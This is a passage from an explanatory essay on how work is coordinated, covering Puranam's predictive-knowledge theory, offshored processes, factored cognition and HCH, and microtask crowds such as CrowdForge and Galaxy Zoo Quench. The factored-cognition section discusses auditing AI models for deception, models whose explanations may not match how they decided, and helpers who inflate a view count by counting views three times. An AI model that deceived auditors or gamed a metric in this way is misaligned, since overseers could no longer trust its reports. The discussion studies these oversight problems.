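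Walking both routes together would do more, but it would take longer. Suppose the walk takes each writer three hours, and afterwards a change to the routes takes ten minutes of their combined time instead of forty. They would recover those six hours after twelve changes. If the routes are likely to change only twice, a few careful emails would take less time.

The prediction applies only to managers who relay messages. An editor who had walked both routes would probably have asked which steps were meant, as would a good integrator. GlobalSoft's analyst was also a go-between, but had first spent hours learning what the messages meant. A car company that Olson and Olson studied posted engineers to its foreign offices for three years at a time, partly to explain each side's behavior to the other. At Boeing, facilitators helped participants in online meetings understand each other directly by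 making sure the remote sites got a turn to speak and by listening for points that needed clarifying.

Neither body of research tested the prediction by comparing similar teams given either a relay or a richer channel. Experiments in which strangers pass on unfinished work with only notes to guide them come closer. It is also unclear how much understanding the writers must share, since Puranam and colleagues later argued that it can be enough for each to predict what the other will do. And a conflict of interest would remain even if the writers understood each other perfectly, as when both want to end their walk at the same viewpoint at sunset.

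## Puranam and colleagues on predicting what others will do

Two route writers who barely understand each other's work can make their walks meet if each correctly predicts what the other will do. The organization theorist Phanish Puranam and several co-authors built an account of coordination on this idea. It starts with a list of problems that any organization has to solve.

### Four problems every organization must solve

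Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, name four such problems. An organization has to break its goal into tasks (task division), match the tasks with people (task allocation), give people a reason to do them (reward provision), and make sure they know enough to do their own tasks and fit them to everyone else's (information provision). Rewards can't make up for missing information, nor can information make up for missing rewards. Twelve writers will produce a muddle if they are well paid but know nothing of each other's chapters, or if they are well informed but don't care how the guide turns out.

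Researchers had been calling for new theories to explain Linux, Wikipedia and other unfamiliar ways of working. Puranam and colleagues replied that a form of organizing is new only if it solves at least one of the four problems differently from existing organizations with similar goals. Researchers should therefore compare Wikipedia with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose editors assigned topics to experts, rather than with Microsoft. Wikipedia's contributors pick their own topics, which is new for an encyclopedia but familiar from charities. If a solution is familiar from elsewhere, an existing theory may explain it.

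Puranam and colleagues suspect that most new forms of organizing combine old solutions in new ways. For example, people can choose their own tasks only if they can see what needs doing, and those who choose a task because they like it may need less pay.

The table applies this test to two of the forms that the city guide's publisher might use.

| Problem | Microtask market, compared with a data-entry office | Flash organization, compared with a product design firm |
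|---|---|---|
| Task division | Much the same, since one person designs the tasks beforehand | Leaders set it, but any worker can formally propose changes |
| Task allocation | Strangers pick tasks from an open list | Outside experts join on demand to fill roles |
| Reward provision | A few cents per task instead of a wage | Pay for a temporary job instead of a lasting one |
| Information provision | The instructions have to contain everything | Familiar roles tell people who have never met what to expect |

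The microtask market differs most in how it allocates work. *Internal Crowdsourcing as a New Form of Organizing* (2016), a case study of crowdsourcing inside an organization, also identifies open calls for work as the main departure from fixed assignments. Film crews have long relied on roles in the same way as flash organizations, but a flash organization still passes the test because film crews don't design products.

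Passing the test doesn't show that a form can do without managers. Wikipedia leaves mistakes and duplicate articles for other users to correct, but its founder has said he feels compelled to step in over libelous or malicious content.

A manager is one possible answer to the problem of information provision. As in Galbraith's account, an organization can reduce the need for information or give people better ways to communicate. Either way, according to Puranam and colleagues, people need predictive knowledge, the information that lets them act as though they could accurately anticipate each other.

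### When people have to predict each other

In their 2012 article *Organization Design*, Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen worked out who needs predictive knowledge. They began by separating tasks from the people who do them.

Two tasks are interdependent if doing one changes the value of doing the other. As Raveendran and colleagues point out, this holds regardless of who does them. A description of the old-town walk is worth more if the guide also has a map of it. But if the publisher pays the writer by the word and the cartographer by the map, neither loses money when the other does badly, so their pay is not interdependent even though their tasks are. The publisher still needs the map to match the text, and has to ensure this by some means other than pay, such as a specification.

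Pay can also make people depend on each other when their tasks are separate. Suppose two listings writers share a bonus, and careful work by either of them is worth 3 to both. Each writer's income now depends on the other, which Victor and Blackburn's index measures as 9/18, or 0.5. If the colleague's care were worth 6, the index would rise to 36/45, or 0.8. Yet each writer should be careful whatever the other does, so neither needs information from the other. This is why *Organization Design* holds that even interdependence between people does not always require them to exchange information.

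A person needs to predict what another will do when their own best action depends on it. Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen call this epistemic interdependence. The route writers face it if their walks have to cross at one of two flights of steps. The invented payoffs below show the old-town writer's gain first and the hill writer's second.

| | Hill writer uses the east steps | Hill writer uses the west steps |
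|---|---|---|
| **Old-town writer uses the east steps** | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Old-town writer uses the west steps** | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |

Neither flight is better in itself. If the old-town writer predicts the hill writer's choice correctly with probability *q* and matches it, each of them gains on average

2 + 8*q*.

A blind guess, with *q* at 0.5, brings 6. A prediction that is right three times out of four brings 8.

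Thinking harder won't necessarily improve the prediction. The old-town writer's choice depends on what the hill writer will do, which depends on what the hill writer expects the old-town writer to do, and so on. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan argue that many well-known accounts of how people infer each other's thoughts run into this kind of circularity or endless regress. The two guide writers need something besides predictions about each other to settle their choices, such as a habit from an earlier guide.

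They could also take turns. If the old-town writer finishes first and the hill writer can see the result, the hill writer matches it and both gain 10. Neither has to guess which steps the other will use, but the guide takes longer to write.

### How a rule can replace prediction

An architect can get the same result without the delay by adding one line to the instructions before work begins: "All walks that pass the church use the east steps." Both writers then gain 10, and neither needs to discuss the crossing or know that the other exists. Each acts as if they had predicted the other's choice correctly, though they are only following the instruction.

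The rule can work even if the writers want slightly different things. Suppose the east steps bring the old-town writer 10 but the hill writer only 6, and the west steps do the reverse. The hill writer may dislike the rule but still loses by breaking it, because a walk that doesn't meet the other one brings only 2, so nobody has to enforce the rule. If the hill writer could gain 12 by ending the walk somewhere else, the architect's written rule would no longer be enough.

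The architect has replaced the writers' knowledge with architectural knowledge, which Baldwin, quoted by Puranam and colleagues, defines as "knowledge about the components of a complex system and how they are ...". Here it means knowing that the two walks meet at the church and that people can use the east steps. The architect doesn't have to know anything about either writer. Puranam and colleagues add that people acquire such knowledge from experience and are more likely to have it when they understand the goal well. For example, someone who has published twenty city guides knows that walks tend to meet at churches.

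Experience may not help much with unfamiliar work. Raveendran and colleagues describe a study by Cohen (2013) of nine healthcare organizations that installed identical DNA sequencers. The staff formed different ideas of what the machine was for, and the organizations divided the work differently, so an architect could not have planned those jobs from knowledge of the machine alone.

Workers who act as their own architects can divide work badly too. In laboratory experiments from 2016, also described by Raveendran and colleagues, groups decided how to divide the assembly of a toy model. Their previous experience of working together strongly influenced how they divided the tasks and made the allocation worse.

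### Offshored business processes

Firms that move office work such as payroll or insurance claims to another country face this problem on a large scale, because the work abroad often has to fit with work that stays at home. Kannan Srikanth organized a conference session on the problem in 2007. Its outline, the University of Southern Denmark's *Achieving Coordination in Distributed Work* (2007), describes complex offshored work as too uncertain to plan in advance, and the technology of the time as not good enough for people to adjust to each other continually across sites.

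Srikanth and Puranam (2011), in *Integrating distributed work*, looked at how firms coped. They analyzed surveys on 126 offshored processes and compared three approaches:

- Modular design divides the work so that the two sites have little to coordinate.
- Ongoing communication lets the sites settle matters as they come up.
- Tacit coordination relies on what people at both sites already know or can see, including their common ground. For example, a clerk abroad who sees that the home office has marked an invoice as disputed can hold the payment without a message from anyone.

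Srikanth and Puranam found that interdependence between the offshored work and the work at home could lower the performance of the offshored process. Making the work modular, opening communication channels and building common ground all reduced this harm. Building common ground was distinct from the other two approaches, and the results suggest that firms may invest too little in it.

The finding fits the idea that coordination can draw on different people's knowledge. Modular design uses the architect's knowledge, tacit coordination uses the workers', and communication lets the workers learn what they don't know. However, the firms chose their own methods, and those that invested in common ground may also have been better run in other ways, so the survey can't show how much any one method would help a firm that adopted it.

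Modular design seems to work less well for research. *Efficacy of R&D Work in Offshore Captive Centers* surveyed 132 research and development centers that multinational companies set up in India and found that dividing the work into modules across locations was largely ineffective, at least for the less routine tasks. One would expect this if architects know less about how the parts of new work will affect each other.

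### When neither the workers nor the architect knows enough

These arguments imply that a manager is necessary only when the workers can't predict each other and the architect doesn't know enough in advance about how the parts fit. Workers who can predict each other can coordinate on their own, and if the architect knows how the parts fit, the workers can follow a rule instead.

Suppose the city closes the east steps after the architect has left. The walks could now cross at the west steps or at a footbridge, so the writers face the same table as before, with the footbridge in place of the east steps. If they guess, they average 6 again. The architect could have named a replacement for the east steps. But if the walks pass ten landmarks, each open or closed, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and simple replacements may not produce a sensible route for all of them. An editor has to handle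 only the combination that occurs. The editor picks the west steps and tells both writers, and the gain returns to 10.

This condition alone doesn't justify a manager, because two writers who know each other could coordinate just as well by phone. The workers must also be unable to find out what they need with reasonable effort during the work, as when microtask workers can't call each other because they don't know who else is working on the guide.

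A manager won't necessarily know the answer either. In *Coordinated Exploration*, Knudsen and Srikanth (2014) consider specialists who have to discover together what works, such as engineers designing a windmill's blades. A light, curved blade catches the wind well but tends to be weak, and the engineer who understands structures knows little about aerodynamics. Unlike the route writers, this engineer and the aerodynamics specialist can't draw up a payoff table, because neither knows all the options or what each combination would yield.

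Knudsen and Srikanth used a computer simulation to study this kind of search and found two ways it goes wrong. One is mutual confusion. If both engineers change something and the blade performs worse, neither can tell whose change was to blame, so one of them may give up a correct belief. Sharing more knowledge reduces the confusion but leads to joint myopia, in which the specialists encourage each other to settle on a narrow range of designs too early. They also cite field studies in which more communication between specialists did not reliably improve results.

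This is a reason to doubt that more meetings alone would help. But a manager could tell one engineer to leave the blade's material unchanged for a week while the other tries different curves. The engineers would then know which change had made the difference, though they would test fewer combinations. The manager would need the authority to set the order of the experiments but no special knowledge of windmills.

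### Who knew enough, and how to tell beforehand

A serious objection to the condition is that observers usually decide whether the workers or the architect knew enough after seeing how the project turned out. If the guide turns out well without an editor, they can say that the writers must have predicted each other well or that the instructions must have been thorough. If it turns out badly, they can say that both fell short. The condition then fits any outcome, so it can't predict which will occur. Srikanth and Puranam's survey avoids part of the problem because it treats coordination methods and performance separately. Still, people whose process runs smoothly may remember the two sites as having understood each other all along.

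In some cases, one can work out before people start what they will need to know. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed a method that uses the structure of a cooperative game to calculate which facts about a partner a player needs in order to play as well as possible. A driver, for instance, has to know which side of the road other people use but can ignore the details of how they accelerate. They applied the method to versions of Overcooked, a game in which players cook while working around each other in a kitchen. The method calculates the answer from the game itself, regardless of who later does well, but it requires a full description of the game, including the payoffs. The publisher could supply one for the two flights of steps, but the windmill engineers could not, so the method is least useful in the cases where it is hardest to tell whether a manager is needed.

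A cruder check would work for almost any project. Before the route writers see each other's drafts, the publisher could ask each to mark on a map where the other's walk will go. If they are right about nine crossings in ten, *q* is 0.9 and the predicted average gain in the table is 9.2, close to what a perfect rule would bring. Before the work begins, the architect could also list every surprise that the instructions cover, and the publisher could later compare the list with the surprises that occur. The condition is wrong if the writers predict each other well, the list covers nearly everything, and nobody gains by breaking the rules, but the guide still fails without an editor.

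## Factored cognition and the case for doing without managers

Puranam and colleagues' reasoning implies that workers need no manager if none of them has to predict what another will do. Factored cognition is an attempt to meet that condition for hard thinking by dividing it into small, self-contained questions.

The idea comes from research on AI alignment, which aims to build AI systems that reliably try to help their operators. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the purest form of the idea.

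### A person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano wanted a precise definition of what a person would conclude about a question after thinking about it very carefully. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on interpreting the concept, quotes an early attempt, in which the person spends a few days on the question with all the usual tools and can also consult an oracle that immediately answers any other question. The oracle gives the answer the person would have reached by the same procedure, including access to the oracle.

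In the later version, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If H(*x*, *A*) is the answer a person gives to question *x* when able to consult *A*, then

HCH(*x*) = H(*x*, HCH).

Nobody can build the whole of HCH, because the tree of copies never ends. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* therefore works with finite versions, in which each worker has fifteen minutes and the tree has a limited number of workers. The table shows one way a tree could answer one of the paper's example questions, "What is 351 × 5,019?" Each row is a node, meaning one person working on one question.

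| Node | Question received | Questions asked | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 351 × 5,019 | 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| A | 300 × 5,019 | 3 × 5,019 | 1,505,700 |
| A1 | 3 × 5,019 | None | 15,057 |
| B | 50 × 5,019 | 5 × 5,019 | 250,950 |
| B1 | 5 × 5,019 | None | 25,095 |
| C | 1 × 5,019 | None | 5,019 |

The top node splits the multiplication into three. The person at node A asks for 3 × 5,019, adds two zeros to the answer and returns it. The people at A and B never learn that the original question contained the number 351, or that the other person exists. The top node adds up the three answers.

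Harder questions take more imagination to divide. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, suggests how one might divide a mathematical problem. One node lists possible approaches, and others try each of them. Listing approaches can itself be divided into picking out features of the problem and asking whether anyone has solved a problem with similar features.

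Zhu argues that even this basic tree could do as much mental work as the whole US economy, because corporations are teams of teams of people and a big enough tree could reproduce all their thinking. Zhu also argues that difficult insights come from chains of easier ones. On this view, a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem, given two billion years. Zhu gets this figure by allowing someone with an IQ of 180 two thousand years and multiplying by 100 for each of three steps down the IQ scale. The factors are guesses. The argument is also about one person who remembers all that thinking, whereas each person in a tree starts fresh and has only what others wrote down.

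### Why the steps should be small

Small steps are easy to inspect. If B1 mistakenly returns 25,085, B returns 250,850 and the top node answers 1,761,569. A checker can test whether each of the six nodes' answers follows from that node's question and the answers it received, and will find that only B1's does not. If someone had done the whole sum in their head, the checker would have had no intermediate steps to inspect.

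Anyone can redo a multiplication, but it is much harder to redo an answer to another of Ought's examples, how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. Short, isolated turns also make it hard to hide a plan, because a worker who remembers nothing after fifteen minutes and can pass on only written text can't pursue a private aim for weeks without leaving some trace.

Short judgments also take less work to collect. Training a model on 10,000 fifteen-minute examples would take 2,500 hours of work, a little more than one person does in a year. If each example were a year-long project, they would take 10,000 years of work. In Christiano's approach, a model learns to imitate a group of helpers working together. Several copies of that model then form a stronger group, and the process repeats.

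The inspection argument has a gap, because a checker who has approved every node still doesn't know how the trained model works. Zhu notes that models trained this way do not reason in a tree. The tree supplies some of their training, but nothing forces them to reach an answer by the same small steps. Christiano's approach therefore adds other safeguards, such as random audits in which the model has to justify what it did.

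### Many local managers and no general one

Any node that asks questions does much of a manager's job. It divides its own question, decides how much effort each part deserves, and combines the answers. In one of Ought's designs, each node has a budget of calls and limits how many each part may use. A node with 100 calls to compile a list of nightclubs might use 80 to find out which are still open and 20 to find their prices.

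A person at such a node has their own question and all the answers from the people they consult, so they see more than any of those people do. But they don't know what their question is for or, unless they ask, how the people below reached their answers. So factored cognition still has managers, but it tries to avoid needing one who understands the whole.

This would relieve the city guide's overloaded editor. The 48 exceptions a day that took one editor twelve hours could go to 48 nodes, all working at once for fifteen minutes each. However, each node would decide without knowing what the others were deciding, so two of them might give the same six spare pages to different chapters.

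In factored cognition, workers can report surprises in their answers. A microtask worker with a fixed form may have no way to report that a noodle bar has closed, but a worker at a node can include this in the answer, and the worker at the node above can ask a new question. That works only if the first worker realizes that the closure matters. Someone asked "How many tables does the bar have?" might look up last year's number and return it.

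If workers can go back and improve earlier answers, another managerial task is deciding which answer to work on next. No worker can decide this, because each sees only one answer. A program could loop through all the answers, but that might be very inefficient. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) considers it most natural, in the long run, to ask the tree itself, with a question such as which piece of work a particular user should see next. Assigning work then becomes another question to divide, and it is hard for workers who lack context because a good answer depends on the state of the whole project. Ought expected this kind of reasoning to be critical to both "the promise and challenge of factored cognition".

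### Follow-up questions and pointers

In the basic form, which researchers now call weak HCH, each question gets one answer and everything a worker needs must fit into the question. This rules out many simple jobs, such as sorting a list of a million items, which the first worker couldn't read in fifteen minutes.

Christiano's later version, Strong HCH, relaxes these limits. As Ought describes it, a node can send follow-up messages to a helper it has already consulted. Ought combines this with pointers, which are labels that stand for material without showing it. A worker can pass on a pointer to the list without opening it, or open it and look at a small part. A pointer can also stand for another helper, so one node can put two others in touch.

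That would help the two route writers who had different flights of steps in mind. In weak HCH, the node above them has to rely on its question having been clear. With a pointer to the old-town writer, the hill writer could ask directly which steps to use. Strong HCH thus restores some of the mutual adjustment that weak HCH leaves out.

Nobody can store a human worker's state of mind and resume it later, so Ought proposed that a different worker handle each message and rely on the notes. The hill writer's second question would go to someone who had not seen the first one before but could read it.

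Zhu describes a looser version of Strong HCH, in which the people in the tree also share a memory that all can read and change. Zhu hopes this would let them build up knowledge that none could acquire alone, like ants in a colony, but is unsure how it would work in detail. Ought had a reason to avoid shared material that anyone can change. If a worker's actions affect only the node that asked, the worker's duty is simple: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If an edit can also change what strangers elsewhere in the tree read, the worker needs to consider them too, which requires knowing something about the whole tree.

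### Twelve chapters, 66 pairs

Reciprocal dependence is the hardest case for a tree. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

The worker at the top node asks for the guide's twelve chapters and then has a worker check each of the 66 pairs for conflicts. Two eight-page chapters with 300 words a page contain 4,800 words, which take twenty minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A worker with fifteen minutes must therefore ask others for something shorter, such as a list of the streets in each chapter. Some problems don't show up in any pair. If every chapter runs slightly over eight pages, all 66 pairs may fit together while the guide exceeds 96 pages. A worker can easily catch this problem by adding up the chapter lengths, without reading the text.

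Suppose the checks find *c* conflicts and each repair causes *r* new ones on average. The first round takes *c* repairs, the next takes *cr*, the one after that *cr*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

*c* + *cr* + *cr*² + … = *c* / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit. Each repair also changes a chapter that belongs to eleven pairs, so all eleven need to be checked again. With ten conflicts at the start, the work adds up as follows.

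| New conflicts per repair (*r*) | Total repairs | Pair checks, including the first 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 203.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 286 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,166 |
| 1 | Ten more every round | No end |

Let *p* be the chance that a change to one chapter makes a repair necessary in any particular other chapter. There are eleven others, so *r* = 11*p*, and the repairs end only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Cutting the guide into smaller pieces can raise *r*. With 24 half-chapters, *r* = 23*p*, so if *p* stays at 5%, *r* rises from 0.55 to 1.15. Half a chapter probably has fewer connections to the rest than a whole one, but *p* would have to fall by more than half to keep *r* from rising.

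The top node can lower *r* by settling the interfaces before anyone writes. It could ask where the walks should start, end and cross, then give every writer a pointer to the answer. The writers could change whatever they liked between the fixed points. If this reduced *p* from 8% to 2%, *r* would drop from 0.88 to 0.22, and the number of repairs from 83 to 13. But the top node would then be acting as an architect, and would need to know enough about the walks to choose the right points.

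Ought proposed keeping track of repairs by marking work as stale, meaning that somebody must look at it again. When a worker changes an answer, the system marks the work of the node above. If the worker at that node then rewrites a question, the system marks the work below too. A new starting point for the hill walk would therefore reach the old-town writer only if the worker at the node above both walks noticed that it mattered. Marking work as stale doesn't lower *r*.

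### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people can't divide problems in general. He accepts that they can divide some very well, as in production lines and competitive markets. But a tree has to divide whatever question it receives, and then the parts, so a single part that nobody can divide may spoil the result. If 100 questions each had an independent 99% chance of dividing well, all of them would do so only 37% of the time.

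Wentworth's evidence is mostly everyday experience. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects the two together to write a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contract law. Much of what the owner wants is hard to put into words, and the lawyer doesn't know which questions would bring it out. The same happens between product designers and engineers. These comparisons are plausible, but Wentworth didn't measure them, and an owner with legal training has an advantage unrelated to how the work is divided. Experiments such as Ought's with programming puzzles are a more direct test.

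Defenders of factored cognition reply that a tree of copies, unlike a human organization, can use as much labor as it needs. In HCH, a node that finds something hard to explain can assign a thousand copies to explaining it. This addresses the objection that coordination takes too much labor, but it doesn't help when repairs cause at least as many conflicts as they fix. The node at the top also has only fifteen minutes to read what comes back.

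Another reply is that the copies of Hugh in the tree all want the same thing. Economic theories of the firm attribute much of the inefficiency of organizations to people's differing interests, which the copies don't have. Wentworth answers that startups of about twenty people who shared a goal still had plenty of coordination problems. Victor and Blackburn's distinction between dependence and conflict of interest supports Wentworth here, since identical interests remove the conflict but not the dependence.

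Good intentions can also cause problems. If each node passes on whichever of its helpers' answers seems most urgent or convincing, the answers that reach the top will be unusually persuasive, whether or not they are true. *Epistemology of HCH* discusses a related worry, that a sufficiently altruistic person might ignore the question and return something more important. For example, if asked for the price of coffee at the harbor, they might return a cure for a type of cancer.

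The best reply is that a firm that wants 1,000 employees to follow an elaborate procedure has to teach it 1,000 times, while a developer can teach it to one model and make as many copies as needed. That would make it worthwhile to design far more careful rules for asking, answering and checking questions than any human organization could practically teach. Wentworth accepts this point, but thinks that if so much depends on the procedure, researchers should put it at the center of their proposals and test it on people. An architect still has to design the procedure that every copy follows, so this reply supports better planning but leaves open what happens in situations the plan doesn't cover.

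Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, set a more specific challenge in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He asks how clever workers who know only arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks, if each works for a single day, which is long enough to learn algebra. Yudkowsky doesn't allow the workers to carry out the steps of a computer program that does the thinking for them. They could do this in principle, because people who follow simple written instructions can run any program by hand. But no worker would understand what the program was doing, even though each step would be easy to inspect.

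### The price of trusting someone who sees the whole

So a checker can approve every step and still miss a bad result. Zhu gives an example in which each group of helpers does what it was asked to do. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which knows only that it should raise the view count, does so by counting every view three times.

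Ought recognized this problem and proposed a command that gives a worker a pointer to the entire tree. The worker could then ask helpers to examine parts of it for mistakes that nobody could see from a single position in the tree. But each helper could look at only a small part, and Ought thought finding these mistakes would be hard for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in small pieces. A tree that could overcome those difficulties might not need to examine itself.

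Adding a coordinator that reads everything, as an orchestrator with full access to its agents' work might, would help catch problems such as revenue that hadn't moved or two chapters that had claimed the same pages. But developers wanted small steps because they could check them, and the coordinator's decisions are hard to check. If it moves six pages from the museum to the markets, the reason may depend on a comparison of all twelve chapters. One checker would need two hours to read the guide's 28,800 words. Eight checkers could each read an eighth of it in fifteen minutes, but none of them would have seen enough to judge the decision.

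The coordinator could write down its reasons. In Christiano's approach, the overseer would train a model to answer detailed questions about its own actions, audit it at random and penalize it heavily for deception. Zhu concedes that the answers may not match how the model decided, and relies on honesty being the easiest way to pass the audits.

A developer could also let the coordinator read everything but give it no power beyond pointing out conflicts, such as a street that two chapters place in different districts. Workers with little context could check each reported conflict in minutes, so a false alarm would do little harm. But they couldn't check whether the coordinator had reported every conflict it saw, so the developer would still have to trust it to do that.

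## What stopped microtask crowds on open-ended projects

Some years before Ought began working on factored cognition, other researchers were splitting whole projects among strangers who each saw only a small piece. Microtask crowds labeled images and transcribed recordings well, but had far more trouble with open-ended projects, such as designing a website or writing a scientific paper, where nobody can fully describe the finished product in advance.

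Researchers have blamed dependencies between the parts, unclear goals and missing expertise, often together. Retelny (2017) argued in *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations* that goals such as web design require deep subject knowledge and can't be broken down into independent microtasks. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein said in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'* that humanity's most important goals "cannot be predefined" and can't be split into thousands of independent parts.

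The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Dividing the work better might reduce coupling, and skilled workers might make up for a lack of expertise. Unclear goals may require someone to keep making decisions as the work proceeds.

The explanations also predict different failures. If coupling caused the failures, work that people can do separately should go well, and problems should start when the pieces have to fit together. If the goals were unclear, even one person working alone would not have known what to do. If the workers lacked expertise, experts with the same instructions would have succeeded.

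### Articles built from single facts

In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, a system for doing complex work through microtasks. It uses three kinds of step, named after those in MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines. In a partition step, a worker splits the job, for example by writing the outline of an article. In a map step, many workers each do one small piece, such as finding a single fact for one section. In a reduce step, another worker combines the pieces, for example by turning the facts into a paragraph. The software then puts the paragraphs one after another.

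The developers used CrowdForge to produce five articles about New York City. Each took an average of 36 microtasks and cost $3.26. For comparison, they paid eight people $3.05 each to write an article alone. Fifteen other workers rated each article from 1 to 5 on its use of facts, its language, its structure and how much they liked it.

| | Average length | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdForge articles | 658 words | 4.01 |
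| Articles by one person | 393 words | 3.75 |
| Simple English Wikipedia article | | 3.95 |

The crowd's articles also varied less in quality. With only thirteen articles, the difference in average ratings was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and the raters came from the same market as the writers. Still, the articles by 36 workers who never spoke to each other were rated at least as good as those by one person who could see the whole article.

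They could do so because the parts of a city overview depend little on each other. The paragraph on getting there, for example, can be written without seeing the one about neighborhoods. The twelve strangers' listings could be written this way too, but not their walking routes. Even for the articles, nothing stopped two workers from submitting the same fact.

The weak point was the outline, which one worker wrote and everyone else depended on. A bad outline spoiled one of the five articles. In a separate experiment, workers merged three outlines into one, and judges preferred the merged outlines to the originals 61% of the time. So the crowd could repair some of its own planning mistakes without a manager.

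A harder test was to turn a paper from *Science* into a news story. Two professional journalists helped identify what such a story needs, including an opening, an account of what the scientists did and quotes from experts. The project took 262 worker contributions and cost about $100. The developers first gave workers the paper and asked for the one thing a general reader needs to know, but the workers found this task too big. They did better with only the abstract and a sample opening from another story.

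Four people, including the paper's first author and a journalist, rated the results from 1 to 7. The openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and the descriptions of the research between 1.8 and 4.4. None of the descriptions mentioned one of the paper's important findings, that it is very hard to predict which songs will become popular, though the first author remarked that many professional reporters had missed it too. The workers were novices, but people who knew the trade had already decided what a good story contains.

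### Letting the crowd plan

CrowdForge let workers choose the sections of an article, but its designers chose the sequence of steps. Turkomatic (2012) left more of the planning to the workers, who broke a complex job into smaller tasks and then solved them. *Crowdsourcing Coordination* (Kim and Robert, 2019) describes how Turkomatic displayed the growing plan as a list and a branching diagram that showed whether each task was waiting, in progress or done. The plan resembled Ought's tree of questions, except that the workers were strangers rather than copies of one person.

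Turkomatic let requesters watch the plan develop, change tasks or answers, and ask the crowd for new ones. Its crowds were only partly successful when they planned without supervision, but quality improved substantially when requesters intervened.

A requester who does this is acting as a manager, so Turkomatic is fairly direct evidence that a manager can help a microtask crowd. It is less clear why the requester helped. The requester knows what they want, can see how the tasks fit together, and may plan better than someone earning a few cents, and any of these advantages could explain the improvement. Some of the interventions also came during the planning, when the requester was doing an architect's job.

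### When more workers don't help

A crowd can add workers almost without limit, so one might expect it to make up in numbers for what its members lack. Lee and Makridis (2023), in *A Task-Interdependency Model of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work*, show mathematically why this can fail. In their model, anyone who continues another person's work must first spend time catching up on it. If all workers are alike, even an infinite number of them can't complete a project larger than

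*e* × *t* × *γ* / *d*.

Here *t* is the time each person gives and *e* is how much work they complete per hour. Coupling, *d*, runs from 0 to 1 and is the time needed to catch up on earlier work divided by the time it would take to redo it. The remaining term, *γ*, measures how well the project divides. It is the size of the whole project divided by the largest total for any one part, where a part's total is its own size plus the sizes of any parts its workers must read first.

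Cutting work into smaller pieces helps only if it also reduces how much each worker has to read. Suppose a chapter of the city guide would take one writer 40 hours. Volunteers give two hours each, and reading earlier work takes a fifth as long as doing it. If they work on the chapter one after another, the limit is 2/0.2, or 10 hours' worth of work, because by then a new volunteer would spend both hours reading. If an editor cuts the chapter into five independent parts, *γ* is 5 and the limit rises to 50 hours, so 40 volunteers can finish the chapter, spending nearly 80 hours in total. But if the writer of just one part has to read the other four, *γ* drops back to 1 and the limit to 10 hours.

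Lee and Makridis conclude that crowds of short-term novices hit this limit because *e* and *t* are both low. They think this explains why researchers moved from microtasks to larger tasks and then to experts who stay longer. On this account, coupling and missing expertise are complementary explanations, because each makes the other worse. A worker who is twice as productive, or who stays twice as long, can offset twice as much coupling.

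They also propose a way to measure coupling. If one person does half a job in five hours and a second needs eight hours for the other half, the second person spent the extra three hours catching up, and *d* is 3/5, or 0.6. This works only if the two are equally skilled. In a crowd of strangers, the second person may be slower because they lack expertise, and *d* would then overstate the coupling.

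The model takes the list of subtasks and their sizes as given, so it can't represent a project whose workers don't yet know what the subtasks are. A group of volunteer astronomers failed because they didn't know what their subtasks were.

### Galaxy Zoo Quench

Galaxy Zoo is a project on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help scientists analyze data. Volunteers answer questions about the shapes of galaxies in photographs. Each image goes to several people, and the software takes the consensus. Volunteers had also made their own discoveries, including a new kind of astronomical object known as Hanny's Voorwerp, and some had posted analyses on the discussion boards. So it seemed reasonable to invite them to do a whole piece of research.

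*Coordinating Advanced Crowd Work* (Crowston, Mitchell and Østerlund, 2019) is a case study of the resulting project, Galaxy Zoo Quench. Volunteers were to classify "quenched" galaxies, which have stopped forming stars, compare them with ordinary ones, and then write a short article with the scientists for *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading astronomy journal.

The classification went well and ended in August 2013, slightly late. The volunteers then had to agree on a data set, a stage that the plan had left out. Some questioned how the software had settled on a classification. If three people saw a merger, six saw debris from a merger, two saw both and seven saw neither, the software recorded "neither", although eleven of the eighteen had seen something interesting. The project fixed this by adding the three interesting answers together.

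Excel could also cut short the galaxies' 18-digit identification numbers, so some versions of the file contained wrong numbers. Labels changed between versions. The scientists had chosen 3,002 ordinary galaxies for comparison without involving the volunteers, who asked how they had chosen them and still had doubts after hearing the explanation. Volunteers drew up several smaller samples by different rules but never seemed to agree on which one to use.

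In the next stage, analysis, the lead scientist encouraged the volunteers to "play" with the data and look for interesting trends. Several people could do this at once without waiting for each other, and those who had stayed with the project seemed to have the skills. But they found the task too open-ended and didn't know how to proceed. During this stage the lead scientist became unavailable for some time, and none of the other scientists could take over. The volunteers kept discussing and analyzing the data but never settled on a final set of results, and nobody started writing the article. In 2014 a volunteer tried to revive the project. Other volunteers and three scientists replied, but the project did not restart.

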